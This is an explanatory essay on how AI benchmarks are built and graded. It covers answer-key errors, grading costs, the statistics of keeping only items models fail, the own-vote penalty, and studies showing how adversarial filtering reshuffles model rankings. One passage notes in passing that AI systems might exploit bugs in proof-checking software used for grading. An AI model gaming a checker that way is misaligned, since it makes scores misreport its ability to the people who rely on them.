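Machine-made answer keys contain mistakes. Replacing the contents of *MMBench-Live* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, takes one to two hours and costs about $30. In samples checked by hand, 96% of the answers were correct. At that rate, a 500-item benchmark would have about 20 wrong keys. Checking every item by hand at $100 each would cost $50,000, so most of the saving depends on accepting some errors or checking only a sample.

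Human grading is harder to avoid when a task has no short answer. Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, says human grading was historically far too expensive for benchmarks with a thousand or so items, but he thinks it could make sense for very small ones. In one experiment, Anthropic had AI agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. This produced only one piece of software to grade. Adamczewski puts the cost of running such a test in the tens of thousands of dollars, so a few hours of an expert's time would add little.

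Testing five models on 20 items produces only 100 responses, so even at $500 each, grading would cost $50,000. But a score from so few items is less precise. If a model passes half of 20 items, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points if it passes half of 500.

Another approach is to spend more on building the grader so that each use of it is cheap. Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of research problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that nobody could write an answer key, so each problem has its own program that checks whether a proposed solution works. The project's main cost is paying mathematicians to devise the problems and the checking programs. Each program can then check any number of attempts without anyone reading a proof.

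### Which answer formats are cheap to grade

Multiple choice is the simplest format to grade, since a program only has to compare the model's choice with the answer key. About 24% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam use it. The model only has to recognise the right answer among the options, so the format can't show whether the model would have thought of that answer itself. Plausible wrong options also take work to write. *ELAIPBench* requires the writer to quote evidence from the research paper for every option.

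The other 76% of Humanity's Last Exam asks for a short exact answer. So does the original FrontierMath, where the answer is a whole number or another mathematical object that a script can check. Its designers wanted a guess to have less than a 1% chance of being right, which rules out multiple-choice questions with the usual four or five options. The format leaves out questions that ask for a proof, although mathematicians publish most new results as proofs. A model can get full marks for reaching the right answer through a flawed argument, unless the writer and reviewers have made the problem hard to shortcut.

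Open Problems still has a version of this limitation, because its checking programs work best when the solution is a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to test. A program can confirm that an object has the required properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. One problem in the July 2026 set amounted to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The checker could accept a disproof, but mathematicians would have had to check a proof that the conjecture is true.

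Epoch AI says this rule excludes very many important questions and tilts the set towards combinatorics and number theory. It adds that AI may turn out to be especially good at this kind of problem. If so, the benchmark would overstate AI's ability in mathematics as a whole.

Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, would get around part of this difficulty. Epoch AI decided against it because some of the math problems are hard to express in Lean, a Lean benchmark would also test skill at translating mathematics into code, and AI systems might exploit bugs in the software. But Epoch AI expects such tools to become more important in benchmarks.

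Designers of coding benchmarks can use tests that programmers have already written. SWE-bench's designers paid nobody to write its bug reports, fixes or tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, argue that requiring a completed fix with changes to the tests strongly favours small, isolated bugs. A later human review removed unclear tasks, which narrowed the selection further.

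The reviewers' time estimates support this. They judged that an engineer who knew the code could finish 39% of the 500 tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. Only three tasks would take more than four hours. Brand and Denain also cite an Amazon analysis that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as new features and 4% as refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Almost half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. Engineers also design systems and interpret vague requests, but that work rarely produces a test that a benchmark designer can reuse.

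An existing program can also serve as the whole answer key. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, a model receives a program's documentation and a working copy whose code it cannot read, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The original supplies the correct output for any input, so the designers can set much harder tasks by choosing larger programs. Adamczewski says the largest have about 100,000 lines of code. The format tests how well models build something already precisely specified, but does not test their ability to decide what to build.

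Designers can also start with a known answer and write a question that leads to it. For BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark for agents that search the web, the writer picks an obscure fact and describes it through several clues. Checking an answer against the key is easy, but finding it may take hours of searching. The method excludes questions to which nobody yet knows the answer, and it suits questions with one undisputed answer better than ones on which good sources disagree. The writer also can't easily rule out a second answer that fits all the clues, because that would require the same long search.

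### Epoch AI's account of the old recipe

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a recipe that many reasoning benchmarks have followed. The tasks use only text, the answers are easy to grade, experts can finish within several hours, and experts do better than models. Epoch AI calls this recipe obsolete because models have saturated so many benchmarks that follow it, including GPQA. It recommends relaxing at least one of the four conditions, which it says takes more time and money.

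The added cost depends on the condition, and adding images can still be cheap. Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled them, and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. Epoch AI thinks one person could still make an interesting benchmark of this kind in a week.

METR's figures show that longer tasks cost more to write and much more to try out on people. Tasks beyond experts' abilities need no human baseline and can still be graded automatically, but few people can devise such tasks. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says the hard part of Open Problems is finding unsolved problems that are interesting and have solutions a program can check.

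When a benchmark gives up easy grading, each response costs more to grade. Some designers accept the expense and have people grade the answers, as in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks based on professional work. Epoch AI prefers to limit the cost by using judging that already takes place. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' proofs. The competition had developed its marking process over decades, so nobody had to create one for the models.

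Epoch AI suggests doing the same with conference papers, law review articles and short-story contests. This would save benchmark designers money, but it would still take judges' time. Burnham acknowledges that some academic fields already lack reviewers and suggests that AI companies could pay for the extra work.

### Whether budgets can keep up

One reply to these costs is that the industry can afford them. Burnham said on an Epoch AI podcast that it would be reasonable to measure the benchmarking budget as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. Adamczewski argued that knowing what AI can do matters more as it becomes more powerful, so the value of a good benchmark may rise along with its cost.

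The sums make this plausible. Barber and Denain cite a 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on environments for training its models. The example benchmark, with its 25,000 drafts, would cost $1.3 million, or about 0.13% of that.

Some of the delays are harder to remove by spending more. Many mathematicians can work on Open Problems at once, for example, but Burnham reviews every problem himself. Adamczewski guesses that AI tools make him about twice as fast at building benchmarks, though he and Burnham both say models have poor taste in choosing tasks. Expensive grading also makes it harder to test a new model the day it comes out. Burnham thinks slower scores are acceptable if the tests are closer to real work.

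Larger budgets may also give AI companies more influence over the tests. OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath questions and owns them. Besiroglu and colleagues disclose that OpenAI has access to the questions and to all but 50 of the solutions. Epoch AI owns Open Problems and sells access to the checking programs to help cover its costs. OpenAI was the only buyer when the set launched in July 2026.

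AI companies also want tasks mainly for training. An employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Training requires a grader that can score a very large number of attempts, so these companies spend much of their task budget on more tasks that a machine can grade.

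## What follows mathematically from keeping only failures

When designers keep only the items that a model fails, the benchmark differs from the original pool in ways they can calculate before running an experiment. The model failed some of the kept items by bad luck, and a larger share of the items have wrong answer keys than in the original pool. The benchmark also puts the models used for filtering at a disadvantage, because it leaves out the items they can solve. The size of each effect depends on the pool.

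### Failures that come from bad luck

Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Let p be the probability that a model passes a given item on any one run. If a designer runs the model once and keeps the items it fails, each item stays with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, the model's expected score when it tries the kept items again is

re-run score = E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

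Here E means the average over the original pool. The denominator is the share of items the designer keeps, and the numerator is the share the model fails the first time and passes the second.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each item in one half of a 1,000-item pool and a 50% chance in the other half. On its first run it fails about 50 of the easier items and 250 of the harder ones, so it scores 70%. The designer keeps the 300 failures and launches a benchmark on which the model scores 0%. On a second run, the same model passes about 45 of the 50 easier items and 125 of the 250 harder ones, for a score of 57%.

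Other pools can have the same first score and a very different second one:

| Pool | First run, all items | Second run, kept items |
|---|---|---|
| Every item has p = 0.7 | 70% | 70% |
| Half have p = 0.9, half have p = 0.5 | 70% | 57% |
| 70% have p = 1, 30% have p = 0 | 70% | 0% |

In the first pool, only luck separates the kept items from the rest. In the last, the model can never do the kept items. Rearranging the formula shows what matters:

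re-run score = average p − (variance of p) / (1 − average p)

The more the items differ in how hard they are for the model, the less its score recovers.

shash42 gives an example like the first row, but with a new model taking the second test. A designer keeps the 30% of items that a leading model gets wrong and launches at 0%. The new model's expected score is then 70%, assuming that it is as good as the old one on the full pool and that the two models' errors are uncorrelated. The essay grants that the second assumption doesn't hold in practice, since many of the removed items may really be easier for today's models. If q is the new model's chance of passing an item, its expected score is

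new model's score = average q − Cov(p, q) / (1 − average p)

The covariance, Cov(p, q), is positive when the two models tend to find the same items easy, and it pulls the score below 70%.

Even a partial effect can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a new model raises the pass rates in the mixed pool from 90% to 95% and from 50% to 60%. Its score on the full pool rises from 70% to 77.5%. On the 300 kept items it scores 66%, which is 66 points above the old model's launch score of 0% but only about nine points above the old model's score on a second run.

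These calculations matter only if many items have a p well away from both 0 and 1. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports screening 11 public benchmarks by running three models ten times each on 30 items per benchmark. The researchers then picked three benchmarks, requiring that at least 35% of the screened items had a pass rate between 10% and 90% for at least one model. Because they selected for such items, the share in other benchmarks may be lower. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the average of p(1 − p), the numerator of the re-run formula. In comparisons between two models, randomness across re-runs typically added more noise than the choice of questions did.

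Older adversary models such as BERT normally give the same answer every time, so p is 0 or 1, which is why BERT scored exactly 0% on the first round of Adversarial NLI. Humanity's Last Exam is close to this case. The four models that screened all its questions later scored at most 8.0%, which Phan and colleagues attribute to "inherent noise in model inference". Bad luck therefore seems to explain few of the original failures. But the evaluators set most of the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so a second run may have partly repeated the first.

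Requiring several failures before keeping an item helps less than one might expect. If the model has to fail four times in a row, the mixed pool shrinks from 1,000 items to about 31. Nearly all of these have p = 0.5, so the model still passes about half of them on its next try. Letting writers retry raises the re-run score. If they can submit each item up to five times, with wording changes that don't make it harder, the score rises from 57% to 62%, because each retry gives the model another chance to fail.

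Designers can avoid most of the confusion by rerunning the adversary models on the finished benchmark and publishing those scores, as Phan and colleagues did.

### Why wrong answer keys survive

If an item has a wrong key, a model that answers it correctly fails, so the item passes the filter. Let e be the share of items in the pool with wrong keys, and let a be the share of sound items that the model gets right. If the model never happens to match a wrong key, then among the kept items

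wrong share = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The denominator is again the share of the pool that the designer keeps, so keeping one item in five multiplies the share of wrong keys by five.

The table starts from 1,000 items, of which 30 have wrong answer keys. In the last column, expert reviewers catch 80% of the wrong keys and remove no sound items.

| Sound items the model gets right | Sound items kept | Wrong keys kept | Wrong share | Wrong share after review |
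|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% | 1% |
| 80% | 194 | 30 | 13% | 3% |
| 95% | about 49 | 30 | 38% | 11% |
| 99% | about 10 | 30 | 76% | 38% |

The pool is equally accurate in every row. The share of wrong items among those kept rises because a better model answers more of the sound items correctly, and those items are removed. Before review, a benchmark in the third row would also have very little headroom, because a model that answered every item correctly would score only 62%.

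If reviewers catch a share d of the wrong keys, the formula becomes

wrong share after review = e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − a))

The filter removed a fraction a of the sound items, so reviewers have to remove the same fraction of the wrong ones (d = a) to return the share of wrong items to its original level. If the model gets 95% of sound items right, reviewers have to catch 95% of the errors. That standard is hard to meet for reviewers who, like those for Humanity's Last Exam, don't have to verify an answer that would take more than five minutes to check.

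That exam's designers sent about 13,000 of 70,000 logged attempts to review, or 19%. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and the models matched none of those keys, about 16% of the questions that reached reviewers would have had wrong keys. The 3% is an illustration, since nobody measured the error rate before filtering. After several rounds of corrections, the organisers estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, though the experts can also be mistaken.

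Models sometimes match a wrong key, especially when they share a common misconception with the person who wrote it. If the model matched 20% of the wrong keys in the third row, the wrong share would fall from 38% to 33%.

Requiring repeated failures to filter out bad luck makes this problem worse. If 30 of the 1,000 items in the earlier pool with pass rates of 90% and 50% have wrong keys, they make up 9% of the kept items after one failed run and 50% after four. Each extra run removes sound items that the model can sometimes pass, while all 30 items with wrong keys stay. Requiring several different models to fail has a similar effect. A designer who tightens the filter to get a harder benchmark therefore also needs to review the items more carefully.

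### The own-vote penalty

A model on a filtering panel can lose points because its own answers helped choose the items. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proved that this loss, called the own-vote penalty, is never negative when the same answers are used as votes and scored.

An example adapted from Li's shows why. The panel consists of models A, B, C and D, and an item stays if fewer than two of them pass it. Model U is not on the panel but could replace A.

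| Item | A | B | C | D | U | Kept if A votes | Kept if U votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass | no | no |
| 2 | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | yes | yes |
| 3 | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass | yes | no |
| 4 | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail | no | yes |
| 5 | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | yes | yes |

A's vote determines whether items 3 and 4 stay in the benchmark. Exactly one of the other three panel members passes each item, so a second pass removes it. Item 3 stays because A fails it, and item 4 is removed because A passes it. The benchmark then consists of items 2, 3 and 5, and A passes one of the three. If U had voted in A's place, the benchmark would consist of items 2, 4 and 5, and A would pass two. A's penalty is 33 percentage points, but it is that large only because the benchmark has three items.

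The general argument takes a few lines. Let n be the number of items kept when A votes. Let f be the number kept only when A votes, and g the number kept only when U votes. A must have failed all f of the first group, since a pass would have removed them, and passed all g of the second. Let s be A's score when it votes and s′ its score when U votes instead. In the first case A passes s × n items. In the second it passes g more, out of n − f + g items, so

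s′ × (n − f + g) = s × n + g

s′ − s = (f × s′ + g × (1 − s′)) / n

Nothing on the right-hand side of the last line can be negative. In the example, f and g are both 1, n is 3 and s′ is 2/3, which gives a penalty of 1/3. The proof works for any panel, threshold and pool of items. A single adversary model is a panel of one, where every item depends on that model's vote and the model scores zero.

The guarantee no longer holds if the panel members take the finished benchmark again with new answers. Suppose A now passes item 3 and fails item 4. It scores two out of three on the benchmark it helped choose, but would score only one out of three on the other. Li shows that a penalty remains on a fresh run if the new answers tend to pass and fail on the same items as the old ones.

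A single vote usually matters less on a larger panel, because the other members are less often exactly one pass short of removing an item. In Li's simulations on one coding benchmark, the penalty fell from about four points with eight members to under half a point with 96.

An outside model can also gain by making different mistakes. Suppose an adversary model and a newcomer each pass 80 of 100 items and have no failures in common. On a benchmark made of the adversary's failures, the adversary scores 0% and the newcomer scores 100%. Bowman and Dahl warn that this rewards researchers for building models that are different without being better. A developer could even try to gain this advantage deliberately by avoiding the adversary's training data.

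*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a filter that worked on one model and failed on another. The researchers wanted multiple-choice legal questions that a model couldn't answer from the options alone, so they filtered items until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% without seeing the question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items under the same condition.

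### Skills that drop out of the test

Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to test the full range of skills that a task requires. Keeping only failures works against this, because the better the adversary model is at a skill, the fewer items testing it remain. Suppose a reading test covers four skills equally:

| Skill | Items in the pool | Items the adversary passes | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a name | 250 | 250 | 0 |
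| Working out a date | 250 | 240 | 10 |
| Comparing numbers | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Combining several sentences | 250 | 110 | 140 |

Questions that require combining sentences make up a quarter of the original pool but 70% of the filtered benchmark. A later model that could no longer find names would lose up to 25 points on the original pool and none on the filtered benchmark. Its developers could report record reading scores even though the model had become worse at an ordinary reading task.

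Bowman and Dahl call this behaviour "mode-seeking" because the filter concentrates on the areas where the adversary fails most instead of covering the whole task. They don't object to attacking models as such, and they suggest contests that compare several systems by how hard it is to find valid items that defeat each one, alongside regular testing on an ordinary benchmark. Each model in such a contest faces its own attackers, so no single model determines the test.

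In the slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman describes collecting model failures as promising for training data and for analysing model behaviour, but "unfixably broken" as a way to make benchmark test sets. Bowman recommends using the failures to learn which features of language to study. Careful workers would then write a representative sample of items with those features, and others would check them thoroughly. This is slower, but Bowman argues that it is often practical, because benchmarks no longer need to include large training sets and small test sets are safer now that tuning a model's training settings matters much less.

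### How a careful person could score 0%

Careful people often dispute the answers to language tasks. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American English speakers would probably say no, but pedants and regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl cite a study that found significant ambiguity in 20% of the items across several benchmarks for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

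Suppose the answer key for 1,000 such items records the majority view, and a careful reader agrees with it on 950. If a designer keeps only the other 50, that reader scores 0% on the resulting benchmark. A second, equally careful reader whose disagreements with the key are unrelated to the first reader's would score about 95%. Neither score is a good measure of how well these people read.

Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that if a system makes any errors at all, someone can in principle build a test on which it scores zero, and that similar enough systems will also do badly, whatever their ability. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". AFLite avoids the most direct version of this problem because its classifiers are weak, but Bowman says it can still distort scores by an arbitrary amount.

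The conclusion is right about a score published alone. It is too strong if the designer also publishes what the filter removed. Suppose the filter discarded 800 of 1,000 items, and a new model passes half of the 200 that remain. If the model also passes 95% of a random sample of the discarded items, its score on the full pool is about

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%

Running a model on a sample of a few hundred discarded items is cheap when a program grades the answers. To make this possible, designers only have to keep the discarded items and check the answer keys for those in the sample.

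### Understating what models can do

Bowman's wider concern is underclaiming, which means reporting results in a way that implies the best systems are much less capable than they are. Filtered benchmarks make this easy, since a reader may see the low score and never learn how the designers chose the items. Bowman found papers that cited results on Adversarial NLI without mentioning that its writers had set out to fool the models. One paper used the results to claim that language models take no account of negation. Items chosen because models fail them can show that models sometimes mishandle negation, but not how often they do so in ordinary text.

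Bowman expects understating what AI systems can do to backfire, though some researchers may think it safer because low expectations could discourage companies from deploying harmful systems. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to believe researchers who say it understands nothing. It may then also ignore their accurate warnings, such as that the system treats some groups of people unfairly. Understating abilities also makes it harder to prepare for the effects of more capable systems, because technical and policy work has to start well before those systems arrive.

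Bowman doesn't deny that hype is a problem, and wants negative claims held to the same standard of evidence as positive ones. The paper suggests that anyone who describes a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it. For a filtered benchmark, readers would learn from the last disclosure that a launch score near zero was partly the designers' choice.

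### Progress on the hard remainder

Designers can reply that they never meant the score to describe the whole task. They want to know whether models are improving at the part they still fail, and items that every model passes don't measure that. Phan and colleagues offer Humanity's Last Exam as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers who follow AI progress. A model that correctly answers a thousand of its questions has done something that the models of 2024 could not, even if nobody can convert its score into a percentage of all expert knowledge.

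This reply holds if the kept items are hard because they require the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. shash42 advises designers to find out what makes the kept items harder than the removed ones, because later gains will probably come from models improving at that. For example, if the kept mathematics problems are harder because they need longer arguments, a rising score is good evidence of better reasoning, but if they mostly need long multiplication, giving the model a calculator could raise the score just as much.

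Scores from models that weren't used to screen the questions can help explain why models fail them. Grok 2, which wasn't used to screen questions for Humanity's Last Exam, scored 3.0% on it, about the same as GPT-4o, which was. So the questions weren't hard only because of quirks of the screening models. But demanding reasoning, obscure facts and wrong answer keys would each make different models fail the same questions, and telling these causes apart requires people who can check the questions.

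Under one condition, the original score is recoverable from a hardened benchmark. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, sort items into levels by how often a whole population of models gets them wrong. A model's score on the original pool is then

original score = sum over levels of (share of the pool at that level × score at that level)

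Suppose 90% of the original items were easy and 10% hard, but the benchmark has equal numbers of each. A model that passes 95% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones scores 67.5% on the benchmark. Restoring the original proportions gives 89.5%.

Reweighting benchmark results by difficulty can predict a model's score on the original distribution if the benchmark's items at each difficulty level are typical of the original items at that level. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that models sort into ten categories. They made a harder version by combining a random sample with the most difficult images from the rest of the pool. An image classifier trained on the harder version scored 69.1% on it. Reweighting predicted a score of 76.4% on the original distribution, and the measured score was 76.7%. The method did worse when the researchers also evened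 out the number of hard images in each category, which changed the kinds of images at each level. In one such test, on pictures of clothing, it predicted 78.8%, but the true score was 75.0%.

Keeping one model's failures breaks the condition, because the items kept at each difficulty level are the ones that this particular model fails. It can also leave no easy items for estimating a score. A designer who wants a hard benchmark could instead use many models to rate the difficulty of every item in the pool, then draw items at random from each level, taking more from the harder levels.

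## Experiments that filter a benchmark and compare the rankings

Algebra gives the direction of some of these effects, but their size depends on how often different models fail the same items. Researchers can measure the size by scoring many models on a full benchmark, filtering the items, and scoring the same models on what remains. Nearly every model should lose points. If the filter affects all models similarly, their ranking should stay roughly the same.

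### Eighteen adversary models on four datasets

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) ran this experiment with AFLite, a filter that drops items whose answers a simple classifier can predict from a model's embeddings. The four datasets were MNLI and SNLI, which test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which are multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning. Each of 18 language models, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, served in turn as the adversary that supplied the embeddings, and all 18 were then tested on each filtered dataset.

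Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set. After the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, filtered the set, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance. Stronger adversaries generally led to lower scores for all the models, so the filter selected items that were hard for more than one model.

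The few weakest models were an exception, doing slightly better on three of the datasets as the adversary got stronger. One explanation Phang and colleagues offer is that weak models rely on the same crude shortcuts. Filtering with a weak adversary keeps the items on which those shortcuts fail, but a strong adversary can answer some of those items, so filtering with it removes them.

The ranking of the 18 models changed with the adversary. On MNLI and SNLI, strong adversaries scrambled it badly. On the other two datasets, the better models still tended to rank higher, though their exact order varied.

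Models did especially badly when they shared a pretrained base with the adversary. Almost all dropped several places, and none rose. The researchers had trained each model separately from the adversary, so the models weren't simply facing their own earlier mistakes. A company that releases a new version of an adversary model could therefore still be at a disadvantage.

### Bias or noise near chance

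Phang and colleagues interpret the reshuffled rankings in two ways. Filtered benchmarks may be unreliable for comparing models, or a strong filter may leave mostly items that no model can solve, so that all the scores approach the guessing rate and the order is random.

The second reading is plausible for MNLI, where all the models scored between about 35% and 45% under the strongest filters. If 1,000 items remained, eighteen models spread evenly over ten points would be about 0.6 points apart, but the standard error of each score would be about 1.5 points. Neighbouring models would often swap places even if the filter affected them all equally.

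The ranking changes among models that shared the adversary's base look more like bias than noise. Random reshuffling moves strong models down, because they have little room to rise, but it should also move some weaker ones up, and no model that shared the base moved up. The other ranking changes could be either bias or noise.

The filter also tended to keep items that people disagreed on. Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI item, and the datasets included it if at least three chose the same label. Their agreement on the remaining items was lower when the adversary was stronger. They had agreed strongly on the items that the filter removed in its first round. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the disputed items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

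When two models score differently on disputed items, the higher-scoring model may just be the one whose answers more often match those of a narrow majority of crowdworkers. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for these items and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers divide, but this requires more human labelling, which filtering was supposed to reduce.

They also scored their models on Adversarial NLI, whose writers had tried to fool a live model. In the second and third rounds, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa, the adversary in those rounds, scored markedly lower. The pattern matches the filtering results, but only two of the models they tested had served as adversaries for such datasets, so they draw no strong conclusion.

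### What a vote costs

Most newer benchmarks that filter by model failure use a panel of models. Li measured the own-vote penalty, which is how much a model's score drops because its own results helped select the tasks. Li drew random panels from archived results on BigCodeBench and MMLU and applied published filtering rules. Li then replaced each panel member in turn with an outside model, filtered again, and recorded how much the replaced member's score rose. Because any replacement can change the benchmark's difficulty, Li subtracted the change in that member's score when the same outside model replaced a different member.

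| Benchmark | Penalty with 8 models | Penalty with the largest panel |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 4.07 points | 0.39 points (96 models) |
| MMLU | 6.48 points | 1.03 points (64 models) |

Four points is a lot on a leaderboard where neighbouring models are often less than one point apart. Doubling the panel roughly halved the penalty on BigCodeBench. The penalty fell more slowly on MMLU, and even more slowly when Li replaced a member together with its relatives on the panel. A large random panel contains several versions of the same model, and these relatives tend to pass and fail the same items. Their votes lowered a member's score on MMLU by 0.25 to 1.26 points, and this part of the penalty did not shrink as the part from the member's own vote did.

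Enlarging the panel therefore does much to reduce the effect of a model's own vote, but little to reduce the effect of votes from other models in its family. Phang and colleagues had suggested combining several adversaries for a similar reason. They expected this to spread the disadvantage across models, but also to require much more computation and leave the bias towards disputed items in place.

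Li tested how much of the penalty remains on new answers by using BigCodeBench's two formats for each task, a detailed description and a shorter instruction. The panel voted with its answers to one format, and Li scored its members on the other. In a panel of eight models, members lost 1.24 points on the new answers, compared with 4.05 on the answers used to vote. Across panel sizes, and whichever format was used for the vote, 31–34% of the penalty remained.

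So rerunning the panel members before publishing their scores removes only part of the penalty. If designers reuse the same prompts, more than a third may remain, because a second attempt at the same prompt will probably resemble the first more closely than an answer to a reworded task does.

Li then tested whether filling half a panel with models from one family lowers the scores of other models in that family. For each of seven families, Li compared two panels of eight. The first had four models from the family. The second kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models from other families that had similar pass rates. The family's models that were on neither panel scored 0.66 points lower on the first panel's benchmark, relative to similar models from unaffected families. Li detected the effect in six of the seven families, and it was always under one point.

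Varying the panel is worth doing because it adds almost nothing to the cost, though the benefit appears modest in these results. Li didn't test whether the more varied panel gives a more accurate ranking.

### The questions MMLU-Pro kept

Designers don't choose the models they use to filter questions at random. Four of the eight models used to filter MMLU-Pro were versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, so Li checked how Llama 2 models did on the questions that remained after filtering. Of MMLU's 14,042 questions, 6,580 appear in MMLU-Pro with the same text.

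Archived MMLU results exist for five of the eight panel models. When Li scored only the surviving questions, these five lost an average of 1.68 points more than models outside the panel with similar overall accuracy. The effect varied widely, with Llama-2-13b losing 5.36 points and Yi-6B gaining about one.

To check whether filtering changed the ranking, Li counted the pairs of models that switched order between the full set of questions and the filtered set. Some pairs would switch on any smaller set, so Li also counted switches in random subsets the same size as the filtered set. The table also includes this test for BigCodeBench-Hard.

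| Models compared | Pairs | Pairs that switched | Switches in random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: panel models and unrelated models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| MMLU: only those scoring at least 30% on the kept questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |
| MMLU: Llama-2-7b descendants against unrelated models | 770 | 315 | 1–9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |

Most of the 261 switches in the first row involve weak models. The 31 unrelated models that scored below 40% on all of MMLU scored 24–27% on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25%. Among models well above that level, the order was about as stable as on a random sample of questions. This supports the second reading of the 2021 results, in which rankings become unstable because the scores are close to chance.

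The results for the Llama 2 models fit the first interpretation. When Li added 79 models that other developers had built from the panel models, 36 pairs of models switched order by more than sampling error could explain. In all 36, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama 2.

The surviving questions are also harder than a random sample, which could itself cause switches. So Li built further random subsets with the same mix of subjects, estimated difficulty and frequency of each letter as the correct answer. Letter frequency matters because a model that is guessing often favours one letter, and scores higher if that letter is correct more often. These subsets produced only 34–44 switches between Llama-2-7b descendants and unrelated models, compared with 315 on the surviving questions. Unrelated models scoring close to chance also switched more often on the surviving questions than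 on these subsets.

This is fairly strong evidence that the surviving questions put Llama 2's descendants at a disadvantage. It is weaker evidence that the panel's votes caused the disadvantage, because MMLU-Pro's designers also reviewed the questions after the filter, and their release doesn't show which step removed each question. Li calls the filter studies exploratory. They use one archived run per model and prompt format and identify families by model names, and Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the results.

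The results for BigCodeBench-Hard are more reassuring, because the number of ranking switches was within the range for random subsets and sampling error could explain every reversal Li found.

### Removing only what everyone passes

Some filters lower scores but barely affect the ranking. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes one that removes a random 90% of the items that seven models from different organisations all answer correctly and with high confidence. The filter also removes near-duplicates and questions that all the models can answer from the options alone.

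The filter removed 69% of ARC, a set of school science questions, and 43% of MMLU. The best model's score on ARC fell from 93.9% to 83.0%. The researchers compared the rankings of 29 models before and after filtering with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Tau was between 0.95 and 0.98 on the three filtered benchmarks.

The filtering rule mostly explains these results. Removing an item that two models both pass takes one correct answer from each, so it can't change which of them is ahead. A rule that removes only the items every panel model passes therefore keeps the panel in the same order. MMLU-Pro's rule also removes items that five models pass and three fail, and those items help to separate the panel models. In Humanity's Last Exam, a single correct answer removed an exact-answer question, so every panel model failed all the exact-answer questions that remain,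 and the screening answers can't rank the models on them.

The gentler rule leaves less headroom. It also can't separate models that the full benchmark failed to separate. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with public results for SWE-bench Verified. The paper rescored the top 30 systems on the leaderboard using only the 209 tasks that some, but not all, of the top 20 had solved. The gap between first and thirtieth place grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, and three pairs of neighbouring systems swapped places.

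The wider gap does not mean that the filtered benchmark is better at distinguishing systems. A paired test, which compares two systems task by task, could not distinguish the systems in any of the 29 neighbouring pairs before or after the filtering. This test already ignores tasks on which both systems succeed or both fail. Liu and colleagues recommend adding tasks on which the systems disagree and one of them wins more often.

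Their counts also show how selecting tasks that one leading system fails would change the ranking. The top two systems are tied on the full benchmark, each solving 396 of the 500 tasks, including 378 that both solve. If a designer kept only the 104 tasks that the first system fails, the first system would score 0% and the second would solve 18 of them, or 17%. If the designer instead kept only the tasks that the second system fails, the two scores would be swapped.

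### Items that favour one family

A filter can disadvantage a family of models only if its members share strengths and weaknesses that other models don't have. Models with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in their strengths and weaknesses, even when they are built on the same base model. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) compares two models built on Llama 3 that differ by seven correct answers out of 5,761 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One is better at ordering adjectives, and the other at a type of logic puzzle.

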